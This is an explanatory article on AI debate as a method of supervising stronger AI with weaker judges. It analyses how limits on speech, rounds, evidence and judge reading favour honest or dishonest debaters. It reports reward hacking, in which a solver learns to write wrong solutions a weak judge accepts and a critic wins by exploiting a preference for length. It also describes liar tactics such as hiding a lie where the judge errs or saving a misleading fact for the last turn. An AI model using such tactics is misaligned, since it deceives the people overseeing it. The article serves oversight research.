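# Limits on argument length in AI debate and which side they favor

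## How AI debate works and what a length limit restricts

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check alone. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems, and researchers have since tried it with people and with language models in every role. All of these debates limit length, whether by capping the words in a speech, the number of turns, the facts a debater may show or the amount the judge reads. These limits save the judge time, but they can also change who wins.

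### Why a weaker judge might need two AI systems

People can demonstrate some tasks to an AI system. They cannot perform others but can recognize a good result, such as a robot doing a backflip. Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder tasks, where a person who sees the finished answer still cannot tell whether it is right. An AI system could point out flaws in the answer, but its criticisms may also be wrong, and the judge may need help checking them. In a debate, two systems keep answering each other until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check.

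*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that does a quantitative social science project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and write up only the most surprising one. A reader of the finished paper would have to retrace the whole project to notice this, but an opposing AI that had noticed it would only need to point to where it happened.

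A single AI trained with a weak judge can also learn to mislead that judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge that decided whether to reward each solution. As training went on, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a second player argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

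### The debate game and its central claim

The game as Irving and colleagues set it out has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

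The judge needs an instruction for step 4, and the suggested one is to reward whoever "said the most useful true thing." Once training is over, the system can stop after step 2 and answer without debating.

Whether debate works depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, a debater that lies will tend to lose to a competent opponent, and a system trained to win debates will learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical matter, which may hold for some judges and questions and fail for others. Length limits can affect whether it holds, because a refutation too long to fit the limit cannot help the judge.

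In the original game, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. But experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer (the honest side) and the other an incorrect one (the dishonest side). These labels refer only to the answer a debater defends, so the honest side can still say something false. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a study with human debaters, reports that this happened, and that the dishonest side exposed it, in 8% of the debates where the judge chose the wrong answer.

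### Consultancy and hidden texts

To find out whether the opponent adds anything, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. They assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and allowed twice the length per turn so that the judge received as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human ratings, where a model that raters cannot check may learn merely to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is also in the position of a consultancy judge.

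Debate's advantage over consultancy is easy to overrate, though. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. They added an open version, in which the consultant defends the answer it chooses. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prefer open consultancy for the same reason.

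Experiments also need a judge who is weaker than the debaters, on questions whose answers the experimenters know. Irving and colleagues suggested simulating the debaters' greater reasoning ability by giving them information that the judge cannot see. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories of about 27,700 characters. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Because the stories were fiction, the judge could not rely on general knowledge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same approach with language models as debaters.

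Hiding a text from the judge makes length easier to study, because the experimenter controls exactly how much evidence the judge sees. But a debater who has read more than the judge does not necessarily reason better, and some of the benefit of debate may come from passing on quotations. Kenton and colleagues therefore included mathematics, coding and logic tasks with no hidden text in their 2024 study. More recently, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a strong model argue about little-known scientific developments, with lay people and weaker models as judges and no hidden text.

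### Four separate limits

Suppose a buyer asks whether a supplier met all twelve conditions of a contract. One AI argues that it did, and another argues that it did not. The file is long and the judge has not read it. The buyer could restrict this debate in four places:

- A speech limit is the most words a debater may use in one turn, say 150.
- A round limit is the most turns each debater gets, say three.
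- An evidence limit is the most verified facts, quotations or pixels a debater may show the judge. Here it might be four documents from the file.
- A reading limit is the most material the judge inspects, however much the debaters have written, say two pages.

Each number can change independently of the others. With 5,000 words per turn but still only four documents, the debater arguing for compliance can discuss all twelve conditions but document only four. With twelve documents but only 20 words per turn, it can submit evidence for every condition but explain almost none of it. Splitting the same number of words over more rounds gives each side more chances to reply without adding length. Both debaters could also write hundreds of pages while the judge reads only the two pages in dispute.

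Published designs combine these limits in different ways. In a game built by Irving and colleagues, two people argue about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. They may talk at length, but each may reveal only one pixel. If a debater misstates the color of a pixel, the opponent can reveal it and win, so choosing not to reveal it amounts to conceding the point. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 could be quotation, and set no fixed number of rounds. The judge decided when to stop and received a small score penalty for each extra round. Khan and colleagues fixed three rounds of 150 words per debater. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues capped the critic at 50, 100 or 150 words but set no cap on the solution it criticized.

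The reading limit has been analyzed most exactly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a problem correctly, and it puts no bound on how much the debaters write. In the paper's cross-examination method, one debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other either accepts all of it or names one step that does not follow. The judge reads the name of that step, its result and the two values that went into it. For a computation with m steps, this takes at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, so the judge reads about 23 bits for a million steps, although the transcript is a million entries long. In the contract debate, the debater for compliance would report on all twelve conditions, the opponent would name condition seven, and the judge would read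 only that entry.

One limit often leads to another, as when a shortage of reading time leads to a limit on evidence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who doesn't have time to check every past minimum wage increase and so asks two opposing economists for four examples each.

### Proof cost and rebuttal cost

The same limit can restrict one side much more than the other. Showing that the supplier met all twelve conditions takes twelve facts, while showing that it failed one takes a single fact. A side's proof length is the length it needs to establish its own answer. With a limit of four documents, the debater for breach can make a complete case if there was a breach, but the debater for compliance cannot, even if the supplier met every condition.

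A side may need much less length to rebut its opponent's case than to prove its own. If the opponent says that the supplier failed condition seven, the debater for compliance needs only one fact, which shows that condition seven was met. If the opponent says only that the supplier failed some condition, the debater needs all twelve facts. So the length a rebuttal needs depends partly on how specific the rules require the other side to be.

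Proof cost is closely related to certificate complexity, a concept in computer science. A certificate is a set of facts about an input that settles the answer, whatever the remaining facts are. *Nearly optimal separations between communication (or query) complexity and partitions* (Kothari, 2015) gives the example of asking whether at least one of n items is a 1. A single item that is a 1 proves "yes," but proving "no" requires all n items. The contract question is the reverse, because "yes" is the answer that takes more facts to prove.

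These figures measure what it takes to show a fact, but finding the fact may take much more work. Li and colleagues consider a claim that rests on a majority of 99 published papers. If a debater falsely claims a majority by saying that two-thirds of the papers support it, about a quarter of those papers must be misreported, and an opponent who checks a few at random will soon find one. If the debater says that 50 of the 99 support it, a single misreported paper could make the claim false, and the opponent may have to check all 50. The contract claim resembles the second case, because one failed condition overturns it and a random check would find that condition one time in twelve.

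### Three effects of a limit

A limit can favor the honest side, favor whichever side can make its case in fewer words, or make verdicts more random for both sides. These effects are easy to confuse in results from only one kind of question. The invented figures below show how often the honest side might win the contract debate before and after a new limit.

| | Supplier complied | Supplier breached | Average of the two |
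|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Limit favors the truth | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Limit favors the cheaper case | 55% | 85% | 70% |
| Limit makes verdicts noisier | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A length limit favors the truth when it weakens the dishonest debater more than the honest one, whichever answer is correct. Irving and colleagues hoped short statements would have roughly this effect, because a debater would need several of them to manipulate the judge, and the opponent could expose the attempt in between.

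The four-document limit is a candidate for the third row. It helps the honest side when there was a breach and hurts it when there was none, so someone who tested it only on breached contracts would conclude that it favors honesty. Removing a limit can also favor one side whether or not that side is honest. When Kenton and colleagues first trained their critic without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. Nearly two-thirds of the solver's answers were correct at the start of training, so the critic must have been wrong in many of the debates it won.

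Randomness in the judge's decisions pulls the honest side's win rate toward 50%. A limit of twenty words per turn might have this effect if neither debater could explain anything and the judge had to guess. The change would look like a loss for honesty if the honest side had been winning more than half of its debates, and like a gain if it had been winning less than half.

### Honest win rate and judge accuracy

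The honest win rate is the share of debates won by the side arguing for the correct answer. It is the right measure here because debaters are rewarded for winning. Training under a given length limit therefore pushes systems toward honesty if the honest side wins more often, and teaches them to mislead if the dishonest side does.

When one debater defends the correct answer, the other defends an incorrect one, and the judge must choose between them, the honest debater's win rate equals the judge's accuracy. Heckett and Conitzer measure the complement, the chance that the side that should lose wins. Differences in skill can distort the results, since a strong model defending the wrong answer may beat a weak one defending the right answer. Khan and colleagues avoid this by calculating judge accuracy from debates between two copies of the same model.

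The two measures differ when the sides are not fixed. In the format that Elasky and colleagues used, a critic may agree with the proposed answer, so both debaters can win or both can lose, and there may be no honest side to count. They also warn that a judge who leans toward one verdict can score well on plain accuracy. If nine suppliers in ten comply, a judge who always answers "complied" is right 90% of the time, and the honest side loses every debate about a breach. Reporting the honest win rate separately for each correct answer, as in the table, reveals this bias.

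An honest win rate should also be compared with the judges' accuracy before the debate. The human judges Carro and colleagues studied chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterward. The second figure alone would seem little better than guessing.

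## Why a short debate can settle a long argument

A full case for an answer may run to thousands of steps, but the honest side may not have to present all of it. Irving and colleagues argue that a few short turns can be enough, because the debaters' disagreements reveal which small part of the case matters. Their argument has four premises:

1. The reasons for an answer form a tree, in which each claim depends on further claims and meets objections that have replies of their own.
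2. Two strong opponents follow a single path through this tree, because each picks the reply that hurts the other most.
3. A debater who cannot answer one flaw loses, however many good points it has made.
4. The path ends in a claim that the judge can check.

If all four hold, a length limit doesn't harm the honest side as long as the debate can still reach the end of the path.

### A single path through the tree

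Irving and colleagues give an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

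A full comparison would also cover the beaches, the summer weather in Alaska and the case for other places, such as Hawaii, but the debaters skip all of this. Alice wants to win, so if she had known a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. When that objection fails, the judge can infer that the ones she left out would have failed too. This inference is less reliable if Alice is a weak debater, because she may have overlooked an objection that would have won. The same reasoning lets an amateur watch one game of Go between two professionals and guess which of them is stronger, without being able to evaluate their moves.

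A debate can also lead from a question the judge cannot answer to one that takes a minute to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that has written a large change to some software and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which calls a library (code written by someone else). The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the software runs on a different version. A human judge can check which version the software uses without having read the code.

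Where a debate stops can decide who wins it. In the vacation example, the lead passes from Bob to Alice and back to Bob within three statements. A round limit that cut off Bob's last reply would give Alice the win, even if Bali is the better choice. Irving and colleagues therefore would not end a debate when the judge feels sure, since the judge may have felt sure after every statement. They suggest asking the judge's opinion at several points. If the last statement still changes that opinion, the debate has not converged, possibly because the limit is too short.

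### One unanswered flaw is enough

In competitive debating, speakers lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Under a speech limit, this helps whoever can make claims faster than the opponent can rebut them. For AI debate, Irving and colleagues propose instead that refuting one of the opponent's points is enough, even if the opponent made several. If a debater makes twelve claims, the other side can then choose any one of them to refute, and the reply only needs to be long enough to do that.

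The rule requires debaters to commit to specific claims for the rest of the debate. If Alice answers the case for Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii," she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The critic has to commit as well. Suppose Alice says that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is Lemma 23.8. If Bob defends the lemma by citing an earlier theorem, Alice cannot attack that theorem, because she has already accepted everything before the lemma. Without this commitment, she could reject one statement after another, and Bob would run out of turns before she ran out of objections. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues with images of handwritten digits, the honest side also won more often when the liar had to name its answer in advance.

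The one-flaw rule works poorly when a case combines many weak pieces of evidence, since the conclusion may hold even if one piece is bad. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They want experiments before anyone relies on this, because people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Judges may also resist the rule itself and still believe a debater's more moving point after seeing a minor one exposed as misleading.

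### The halving method

Irving and colleagues show that debaters can shorten even a long calculation, which is a single chain of steps that all matter. The debaters state a result for each half and then argue about only one of the halves.

Their example is counting primes, the numbers greater than 1 that only 1 and themselves divide. Take the range of 1,048,576 numbers (2²⁰) starting from 0. It contains 82,025 primes, but suppose Alice says 82,026:

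1. Alice must say how many primes each half contains. She says 43,390 for the lower half and 38,636 for the upper half. The judge checks that these add up to her total.
2. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. Bob says that it is the upper half.
3. Alice must now split the upper half into two quarters and give a count for each, and Bob again says which is wrong.
4. They repeat this until the disputed range is a single number. Suppose it is 1,000,001, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge finds that it equals 101 × 9,901, and Alice loses.

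Each round halves the disputed range, leaving 524,288 numbers after one round, 1,024 after ten and one after 20. The judge therefore does 20 additions and tests one number, and neither debater has to state more than a couple of figures at a time. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of about a billion takes 30. If Alice's original total is right, she can give the right count for any half that Bob disputes, so he cannot win.

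The method works because Alice's answers have to be consistent with each other. She can choose which half contains the false count, but she cannot eliminate it, and each round confines it to a smaller range.

The same approach works for any fixed sequence of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes down the complete state of a computation at its halfway point, and Bob says whether the error comes before or after it. The number of rounds again grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the judge has to look at a complete state in every round, so the method saves little reading if each state is very large. A speech limit would also have to be long enough to fit a complete state.

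### What it means that debate decides PSPACE

To work out how hard a problem such a debate could settle if both sides played perfectly, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. For a question n symbols long, the program's running time may grow like n² or n³, for example, but not like 2ⁿ, which doubles with every added symbol.

Without debaters, the program can settle only the questions it can answer itself. If one AI may show it a proposed solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check. If a second AI may reply, it can settle whether some proposal survives every objection. A third turn lets it settle whether there is a proposal such that every objection has a reply that works, and each further turn adds another layer of this kind. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question,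 debate can decide every problem in a class called PSPACE.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of them would take far too long in practice. For example, no computer could test all of the roughly 10³⁰ numbers with up to 100 binary digits for primality, but two perfect debaters could settle how many are prime in 100 rounds. Other problems of this kind are finding perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

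The number of rounds has to be able to grow, though. With a fixed limit, debate can settle only questions with a limited number of layers of claim and reply. Three rounds may be enough for a question about a short story but far too few for one about a large piece of software, so a limit that works well in an experiment may fail on the harder problems people want to use debate for.

Irving and colleagues treat the theorem as an analogy, since no real system can play every such game perfectly. The theorem is useful because it separates two possible limits on debate, the strength of the debaters and the weakness of the judge. If its assumptions held, only the strength of the debaters would limit what debate can do.

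### How little the judge has to read

The halving method keeps the debaters' turns short, whereas Debate Query Complexity counts only what the judge reads. To prove their results about this measure, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) represent a question as a circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit (a 0 or a 1) from two others. In the cross-examination method from the previous section, the steps one debater writes out are the outputs of these gates. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads log₂(size) + 3 = 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate that the opponent disputes, one is its output and two are its inputs.

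Suppose the opponent picks an AND gate, which should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If the transcript gives its inputs as 1 and 0 and its output as 1, the judge can see the error without knowing what the circuit is for or whether the two inputs are correct. If one of the inputs is wrong, an earlier gate must be faulty, and the opponent should have pointed to that one. A false final answer always means at least one gate is faulty, because a circuit with true inputs and no faulty gates gives the true answer.

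This tiny reading limit works only with a very high speech limit. If the first debater could write only 10,000 gate values, about 99% of the circuit would be missing, and the opponent could not point to an error in the missing part.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a method that requires much less writing. The debaters walk backward through the circuit from its final output. Suppose one debater claims that the output is 0 and the last gate is an AND gate. At least one of its inputs must then be 0, and this debater says which. If that input comes from an OR gate, the opponent claims that the OR gate outputs 1 and must name one of its inputs that is 1. They continue until they reach one bit of the original question, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one bit for each layer they pass through plus this final bit, so the total number of bits is at most the depth of the circuit plus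 one.

The better method depends on the shape of the argument. The table compares two circuits of about a million gates, one with 20 layers and one with 1,024.

| | Bits written | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, walking backward | 20 | 21 |
| 20 layers, pointing to one faulty gate | about 1,050,000 | 23 |
| 1,024 layers, walking backward | 1,024 | 1,025 |
| 1,024 layers, pointing to one faulty gate | about 1,050,000 | 23 |

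For the shallow circuit, walking backward requires less reading from the judge and less writing from the debaters. For the deep circuit, the judge can read 45 times less if the debaters write about 1,000 times more.

The judge's reading cannot shrink much further. If the answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a number of bits proportional to log(n) is enough for every problem in PSPACE (and for a slightly larger class that allows some fixed advice for each input length). In their method, one debater writes out the judge's own reasoning about the debate, and the other points to an error in it. Their summary that a million-bit input needs only around 20 bits of reading, however complex the problem, is a little optimistic because the theorem leaves the constant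 factor open. If checking the debate takes a circuit of a trillion gates, the formula gives 43 bits. That is still very little, so in theory a tight limit on the judge's reading barely weakens debate if the debaters may write enough.

Pointing to one step also makes the honest side's job easier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) apply the method to arguments in which some steps need human judgment, such as whether a clause in a law is acceptable. They prove that the honest side can win with roughly as much work as it takes to carry out the argument once, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. But somebody has to write the whole argument down in steps that a person could check. In the software example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before the reviewer said anything.

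### Spot checks by an opponent who cannot find the flaw

Halving and pointing both require the opponent to know where the error is. Li and colleagues designed a protocol in which the opponent only has to understand how the argument fits together.

Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. If a few errors among the smaller claims could overturn the main claim too easily, Bob can show this, and Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and Alice has to break that one down. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks a single small claim.

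In the protocol, a number ρ, called the fractional block sensitivity, measures how easily errors could overturn a claim. If Alice is lying, Bob's random choice lands on a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level. When Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support her and she needs a majority, ρ is 4. When her claim requires all n smaller claims to be true, ρ is n.

With d levels, one debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose an argument has three levels, each claim breaks into 99 smaller ones, and ρ is 4. Checking everything would require examining 99³, or 970,299, claims. One debate catches a lie at least one time in 64, and about 190 debates catch it with 95% probability. The judge checks only one small claim in each debate. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such an argument if it treats human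 judgment as a black box, meaning that the debaters can consult it but cannot use its inner workings. They therefore call the debate protocol instance-optimal.

The cap on ρ can also favor one answer over the other. In the previous section's contract with twelve conditions, the claim that the supplier met all twelve has a ρ of 12, because one failure overturns it. The claim that the supplier failed condition seven has a ρ of 1, because it depends on a single fact and Bob knows which one to check. With a cap of 4, the debater arguing for compliance would lose even if the supplier had complied, unless it found a less fragile way to make the case. With a cap of 12, it could win, but each debate might catch a false claim of compliance only one time in twelve. Li and colleagues describe the choice of cap as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and limiting the computation needed to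 check them.

### Strong and evenly matched debaters

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which real systems lack. Finding a flaw can be much harder than creating one. In the prime-number example, Bob has to know which half contains the false count. If he can't work this out, he may pick the half that is correct, and Alice will win by telling the truth about it. This problem, which Li and colleagues see as the main weakness of the original result, allows a liar to win with a long argument whose flaw neither debater can locate.

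The debaters must also be about equally strong. Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. They propose having a system debate a copy of itself. But identical systems may still have unequal chances if one of them speaks first. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a significant bias in favor of the second debater when language models take turns. Irving and colleagues had already suggested two ways to deal with order effects: having both sides speak at once, or running each debate twice with the order reversed, which doubles what the judge has to read.

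The same 2025 study questions whether the side with the wrong answer is lying. A model that defends a false answer may believe it, and models in the study were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. A debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer may therefore argue as well as its opponent, which would remove the advantage that honesty was supposed to give the side with the right answer.

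Matching the debaters in skill does not narrow the skill gap between them and the judge. Elasky and colleagues summarize a 2025 comparison of four games that test whether a weaker system can oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

Some of these worries would go away if one AI could prove its answer to the judge without an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that this is possible for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the individual human judgments are wrong. The judge can then spot-check a sample, and in one of their protocols the sample size depends on that fraction, not on the length of the work. They assume that many tasks can be made robust, for example by asking several people the same question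 and taking the majority answer, but they also cite a proof that no such method works for all computations. If the result depends on every judgment, a judge without an opponent would have to check all of them. The contract claim depends on every condition in this way. A random check of a few conditions would probably miss the one that failed, but an opponent who knows which one it is can point it out. An opponent therefore helps most in a short debate when the argument is fragile and the opponent can find the flaw.

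### A judge who gets the last step right

Every method above reduces a long argument to one small check, so an error in that check decides the debate. Irving and colleagues note that their theorem models the judge as limited but free of error. Getting a random 1% of small checks wrong would hardly matter, except that a dishonest debater can choose where to put its lie. In the prime example, Alice can give a false count for any part of the range, so she would look for a number that the judge mistakes for a prime. If the judge has a 1% error rate, a range of a million numbers would give her about 10,000 places to put the lie.

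A judge may also start with a false belief. If Alice opens with a popular misconception, Bob's refutation may depend on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies including a majority vote among judges, better instructions and training.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly address this problem in their 2023 paper by allowing human judgments to vary. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and leaves out one study because it judges the study badly flawed. It must also estimate what share of people would agree, say three-quarters. If the opponent objects, human raters look at that study, and the reviewer wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of how much a small shift in people's judgments could change the final answer. This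 protects against inconsistent raters but not against a mistake that most raters share, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave as an open problem. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also lists good human input among the things debate would need in order to work.

### Questions that do not split cleanly

The halving method works for counting primes because the counts for the two halves add up to the total. Few everyday questions can be split this way. A manager deciding whether to hire someone might weigh experience against references, but there is no agreed way to add them up that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarize all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the parts combine in a way as simple as addition, but are unsure whether it works in general.

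Even a debate about a simple average needs a minimum number of rounds. To dispute the mean of a million measurements, the debaters would have to argue about smaller and smaller groups until they reached a single measurement, as they do with primes. They would also have to describe each group in a way the judge understands.

Random processes cause a different problem. If Alice simulates a process in which each step is partly random, she could choose an unusual but possible outcome at every step, so that each step looks fine but the final result is wildly unlikely. Her opponent cannot expose this by pointing to one step, because no single step is wrong. In 2018, Irving and colleagues left open how to debate such simulations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later proposed that both debaters supply a random number at each step and that the two numbers together determine the outcome, so that neither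 side controls it. But this debate takes one round for every step of the process, so it loses the short transcript that halving allows.

### Arguing that the limit is too short

Some questions cannot be settled in a debate of any practical length. If the judge still has to pick an answer, the judge may confidently pick the wrong one. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified.

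They illustrate this with a debate of 100 moves about who would win a long game. Alice says that the game cannot be settled in 100 moves, and Bob says that it can. Bob then tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be settled; otherwise, Alice has shown that the answer depends on what happens later.

Alice has to be able to keep the game going against an opponent who is trying to end it. Pointing out that the game could go on for a long time is not enough. People have constructed games of Go that last more than 10⁴⁷ moves, but these hardly matter because professional games rarely last more than 400.

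The prime debate shows how this would apply to a round limit. With 15 rounds instead of 20, Alice and Bob would still be arguing about a range of 32 numbers when the debate ended. A judge who could test only one number would have no basis for choosing between them. Either debater could have predicted this and said at the start that 15 rounds were too few.

Judges must not accept such arguments too easily. If a debater can always win by saying that a question is too hard, debates will never produce an answer. In the vacation debate, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska can offset. Irving and colleagues note that researchers could measure how often debaters admit ignorance, but might not notice when a debater should have admitted it and the opponent failed to prove this.

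Letting a debate end with "this cannot be settled here" makes a short limit safer, because saying so honestly does far less damage than a successful lie. Many debate experiments don't allow this outcome, because the judge has to choose one of two answers. In those experiments, a limit that is too short for the question can only make verdicts more random or help the side whose case takes fewer words.

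## When each side may present only a few facts

Halving and pointing to a faulty step both let debaters make claims about things the judge has not seen. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyzed a stricter game they call feature debate, in which debaters can only show facts, one at a time, and the judge has to draw a conclusion from them. The number of facts each side may show often decides who wins, and a low limit can favor either the honest or the dishonest side.

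### The rules of feature debate

The world in this game is a long list of facts, each recorded as a number between 0 and 1. The question is about some combination of them, such as whether the first ten all hold. An answer is also a number between 0 and 1, which for a yes-or-no question works like a probability.

1. Both debaters see every fact, and each gives an answer.
2. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one fact.
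3. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for all the facts, updates them correctly on the 2N facts revealed, and arrives at an estimate.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate gets the higher reward.

Debaters gain nothing by misstating a fact, because the opponent would point this out and the judge can check one fact per debate. N therefore limits both the number of rounds and the amount of evidence. The judge treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them to help one side, a simplification that matters a great deal later.

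The rewards depend on the judge's final estimate, so skilled debaters answer with whatever estimate they expect the judge to reach. If they expect a wrong estimate, both give a wrong answer. Kovařík and Carey measure a debate's error as the distance between the winning answer and the true one.

They prove that if the answer depends on at most N facts, N rounds are enough, because the debater who benefits from the truth can reveal all of these facts without help. They also prove that if the answer depends on N + 1 facts, the error after N rounds can be 1, the largest possible, and for some questions it averages 1/2.

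An error of 1 requires an extreme case, in which the judge considers each fact almost impossible until a debater reveals it. Once debaters have revealed N such facts, the judge still doesn't believe the remaining one. If each fact were as likely as not, one missing fact would leave the judge at a probability of 1/2.

### Three kinds of hard question

**Claims that need every fact.** Take a claim that is true only if ten facts all hold, each with even odds. Suppose all ten hold, but each side may show only six facts. The honest side shows six of the ten, and the dishonest side shows irrelevant facts. Four facts are still unknown, so the judge's belief in the claim is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, and the dishonest side wins. Showing nine facts would raise that belief only to 1/2. If one of the ten did not hold, the honest side would be arguing against the claim and could win by showing that fact alone.

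This limit favors the side that needs fewer facts to make its case, as in the contract with twelve conditions. The size of the advantage depends on what the judge expects. If the judge had thought each fact 90% likely, showing four of the ten would have been enough, since the other six would all hold with a probability of 53%. An honest debater therefore needs to present more facts for a surprising claim than for one the judge already finds plausible.

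The last fact can flip the answer when the answer depends on whether the number of facts that hold is odd or even. For example, a calculation's final sign is right if the calculation contains an even number of sign errors. If each step has a 50% chance of containing one, the judge's probability that the final sign is right stays at exactly 1/2 until the debaters have shown every step. The debater who would lose if every step were shown won't help, so the other has to show them all alone. If the limit doesn't allow that, both debaters do best by answering 1/2, which is never correct.

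If sign errors in the same question are instead rare, say one step in a hundred, a judge who has seen one error and has three steps left to see is 97% sure that the sign is wrong. If the next step shown also contains an error, the judge becomes 98% sure that the sign is right. The judge is confident after every turn, and the side that spoke last is ahead. Neither answer is easier to prove here, so a limit that is too short helps whichever side speaks last. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest checking whether the result changes when the speaking order does.

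A true fact can mislead, and the honest side may need several facts to explain it. In the contract debate, the debater arguing for breach might show an email in which the supplier admits that a shipment was late. But the parties had agreed to move the deadline, and to show this the other debater may need the amended schedule, the buyer's signature on it and the delivery receipt.

Suppose the honest side needs four facts for its own case and the limit is six. Explaining the email takes three more, so the honest side exceeds the limit and loses the debate, even though the dishonest side used only one turn to present the email. In general, if the honest case takes K facts and the opponent has d misleading facts that each take k facts to explain, the honest side needs K + dk facts. A higher limit helps only if the dishonest side runs out of misleading facts. Even a misleading fact that takes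 a single reply to explain can win the debate if it comes in the last turn, when the honest side can no longer reply.

### Many weak facts against a few strong ones

In many other questions, each fact supports the same answer about as strongly whatever the other facts are. Someone choosing a car, for example, can weigh each point for or against it mostly separately. Kovařík and Carey model such questions with facts that are independent of each other once the answer is known.

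The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the judge's belief in an answer. Even odds are 0 on this scale. The strength of a fact is the logarithm of how many times likelier the fact is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. A fact with strength 0.5 is about 1.6 times likelier, and a fact with strength 1.5 about 4.5 times. Strengths simply add up, and each debater shows its strongest facts, so:

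final log-odds = starting log-odds + the N strongest facts for the answer − the N strongest facts against it

Suppose one side has ten facts worth 0.5 each, the other has two facts worth 1.5 each, and the judge starts at even odds.

| Round limit | Total for the ten-fact side | Total for the two-fact side | Belief in the ten-fact side | Belief in the two-fact side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
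| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

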